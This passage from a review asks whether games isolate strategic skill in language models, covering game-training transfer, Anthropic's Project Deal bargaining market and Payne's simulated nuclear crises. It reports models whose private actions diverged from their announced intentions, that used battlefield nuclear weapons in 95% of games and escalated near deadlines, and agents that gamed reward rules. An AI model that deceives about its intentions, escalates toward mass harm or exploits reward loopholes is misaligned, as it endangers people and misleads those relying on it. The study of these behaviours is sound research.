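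With the amount of data fixed, training on a wider variety of games raised the average score from 59.1 with 4 families of games to 63.5 with 23. Training on the 23 families also led to a higher mathematics score than training on ordinary problems (45.7 against 40.6), although the ordinary problems included competition mathematics. Li and colleagues point out that many of the new games require arithmetic to score a hand or a set of goods.

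Training on a game can improve performance on other tasks even when the game has no opponent. *GlyphBench* (2026) cites an earlier finding that training on the single-player games Sokoban or Tetris improved performance on other games, planning problems and an online shopping task. Mathematics problems have no opponent either, so better scores on them are evidence of better reasoning but not of better strategy. *MARSHAL* (2025) comes closer to testing strategy. It reports that self-play on competitive and cooperative games improved language models' performance in groups of agents, although it trained them only on two-player games.

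### Bargaining over real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested language models in a market with real goods and money. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell or buy. Each employee had $100 to spend. Their agents then advertised, haggled and made deals on the office messaging system, without further instructions from the employees.

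Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and goods, but only one run counted. In that run, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, and they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In two of the other runs, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead.

The random assignment made the comparison fair. People represented by Opus completed about two more deals each. When the same item sold in different runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, which are substantial differences given the median price of $12. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale.

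The people with the weaker model did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals about the same as the others did. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of the Opus run and 11 those of the Haiku run, a split that could easily be due to chance.

These results support the claim that Opus bargained better than Haiku in this market, but they do not show that it had a better model of the other side. When Opus sold a lab-grown ruby, it asked for $60, and competing buyers pushed the price to $65. Haiku asked for $40 and accepted $35. Opus's higher opening price could explain the difference, even if Opus had no insight into the buyers.

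The market also ran in a friendly setting, among volunteers from a single company, and did not test whether a determined opponent could manipulate the agents. It also does not show whether skill at games predicts skill at bargaining, because Opus is the more capable model in general and a comparison of two models cannot separate the effect of game skill from that of general capability.

One deal illustrates the problem of unknown payoffs. An agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. It had judged his taste correctly but did not know a second snowboard would be of little use to him.

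### Simulated nuclear crises

No one can run a controlled experiment on a real nuclear crisis. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, instead had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn had three stages:

1. **Reflect.** Each model assesses the situation, its rival and its own judgement.
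2. **Forecast.** It predicts the rival's next action and gives its confidence.
3. **Decide.** It announces an intention and privately chooses an action, which may be different. Both sides then act at the same time.

The models chose from 30 described actions, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The first use of battlefield nuclear weapons scored 450. Occasionally an accident replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and the rival could not tell that it was an accident.

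Because the models made forecasts before acting, Payne could measure their predictions separately from their results. The average error was 85 points for Claude, 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. GPT-5.2 tended to expect more restraint than its rivals showed. These averages are hard to interpret on their own, because predicting that a rival will repeat its last action could also produce a low error during quiet periods.

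Payne found that the forecasts could fail badly when the rival's behaviour changed. Only some scenarios had a deadline. The table gives each model's wins and losses against the other two.

| Model | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was cautious, and its rivals learned to exploit this. When a deadline approached and it was losing, it escalated sharply. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 often failed to carry out its threats, and predicted a conventional attack on the final turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, and an accident turned it into all-out war.

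This gives the rival the same problem as a poker player whose opponent feigns weakness, whether or not GPT-5.2 planned it. Gemini's record of past behaviour was accurate, but it did not account for what the deadline would change. There were few games, and the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

The models used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of games and never chose any of the eight available concessions. One objection is that a simulated crisis is itself a game. A model that treats it as a contest to win has nothing more to lose on the last turn, so even a reckless attack with a small chance of success is a best response. A real leader would also have to consider the people who would die.

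In *Shall we play a game?*, a shorter account of the study, Payne (2026) notes that the models had been reminded of the devastation nuclear war would cause, but a reminder does not make them suffer it. Payne accepts that the scenarios are artificial and argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning. This artificiality weakens any estimate of how often a model would recommend nuclear weapons in a real crisis. It casts less doubt on the finding that a model restrained in one setting was aggressive in another.

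### Do games isolate strategic skill?

Games are useful for studying strategy because they let researchers measure things that are otherwise hidden. Xie and colleagues' hide-and-seek tests, for example, could distinguish bad forecasts from bad responses to good forecasts. In Project Deal, by contrast, even the people who got worse prices did not realise it. Hidden information, bluffing and the need to predict others also occur outside games, so there is reason to study them in games, where a correct answer is available.

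Games also provide favourable conditions for modelling an opponent. If a model cannot infer a simple opponent's beliefs after many rounds with fixed rules and known payoffs, it is unlikely to do better in a single negotiation without fixed rules or known payoffs. A failure in a game can therefore be more informative than a success, as long as the failure does not come from something incidental, such as an illegal move.

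The argument against applying game results elsewhere is that training rewards whatever works under a game's particular rules. The Tartu cars learned where the stop line ended, and a Pong agent learned to find the ball by watching its opponent's paddle. Both strategies earned high rewards but failed when a detail changed. A game's designer also decides in advance who the players are, what they can do and what counts as winning, whereas working these things out is a large part of the problem in the used-car negotiation.

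Gigaflow's scores in CARLA and the benefit of more varied games in GameSmith support the first view, though they mostly show that varied training carries over to related tasks. The Tartu failures and the effect of deadlines in Payne's crises support the second. Project Deal did not compare bargaining with game results, so it does not decide between the two views. A more direct test would be to rate many models on games, have them bargain for real people, and check whether the game ratings predict the prices they negotiate better than a general measure of ability.
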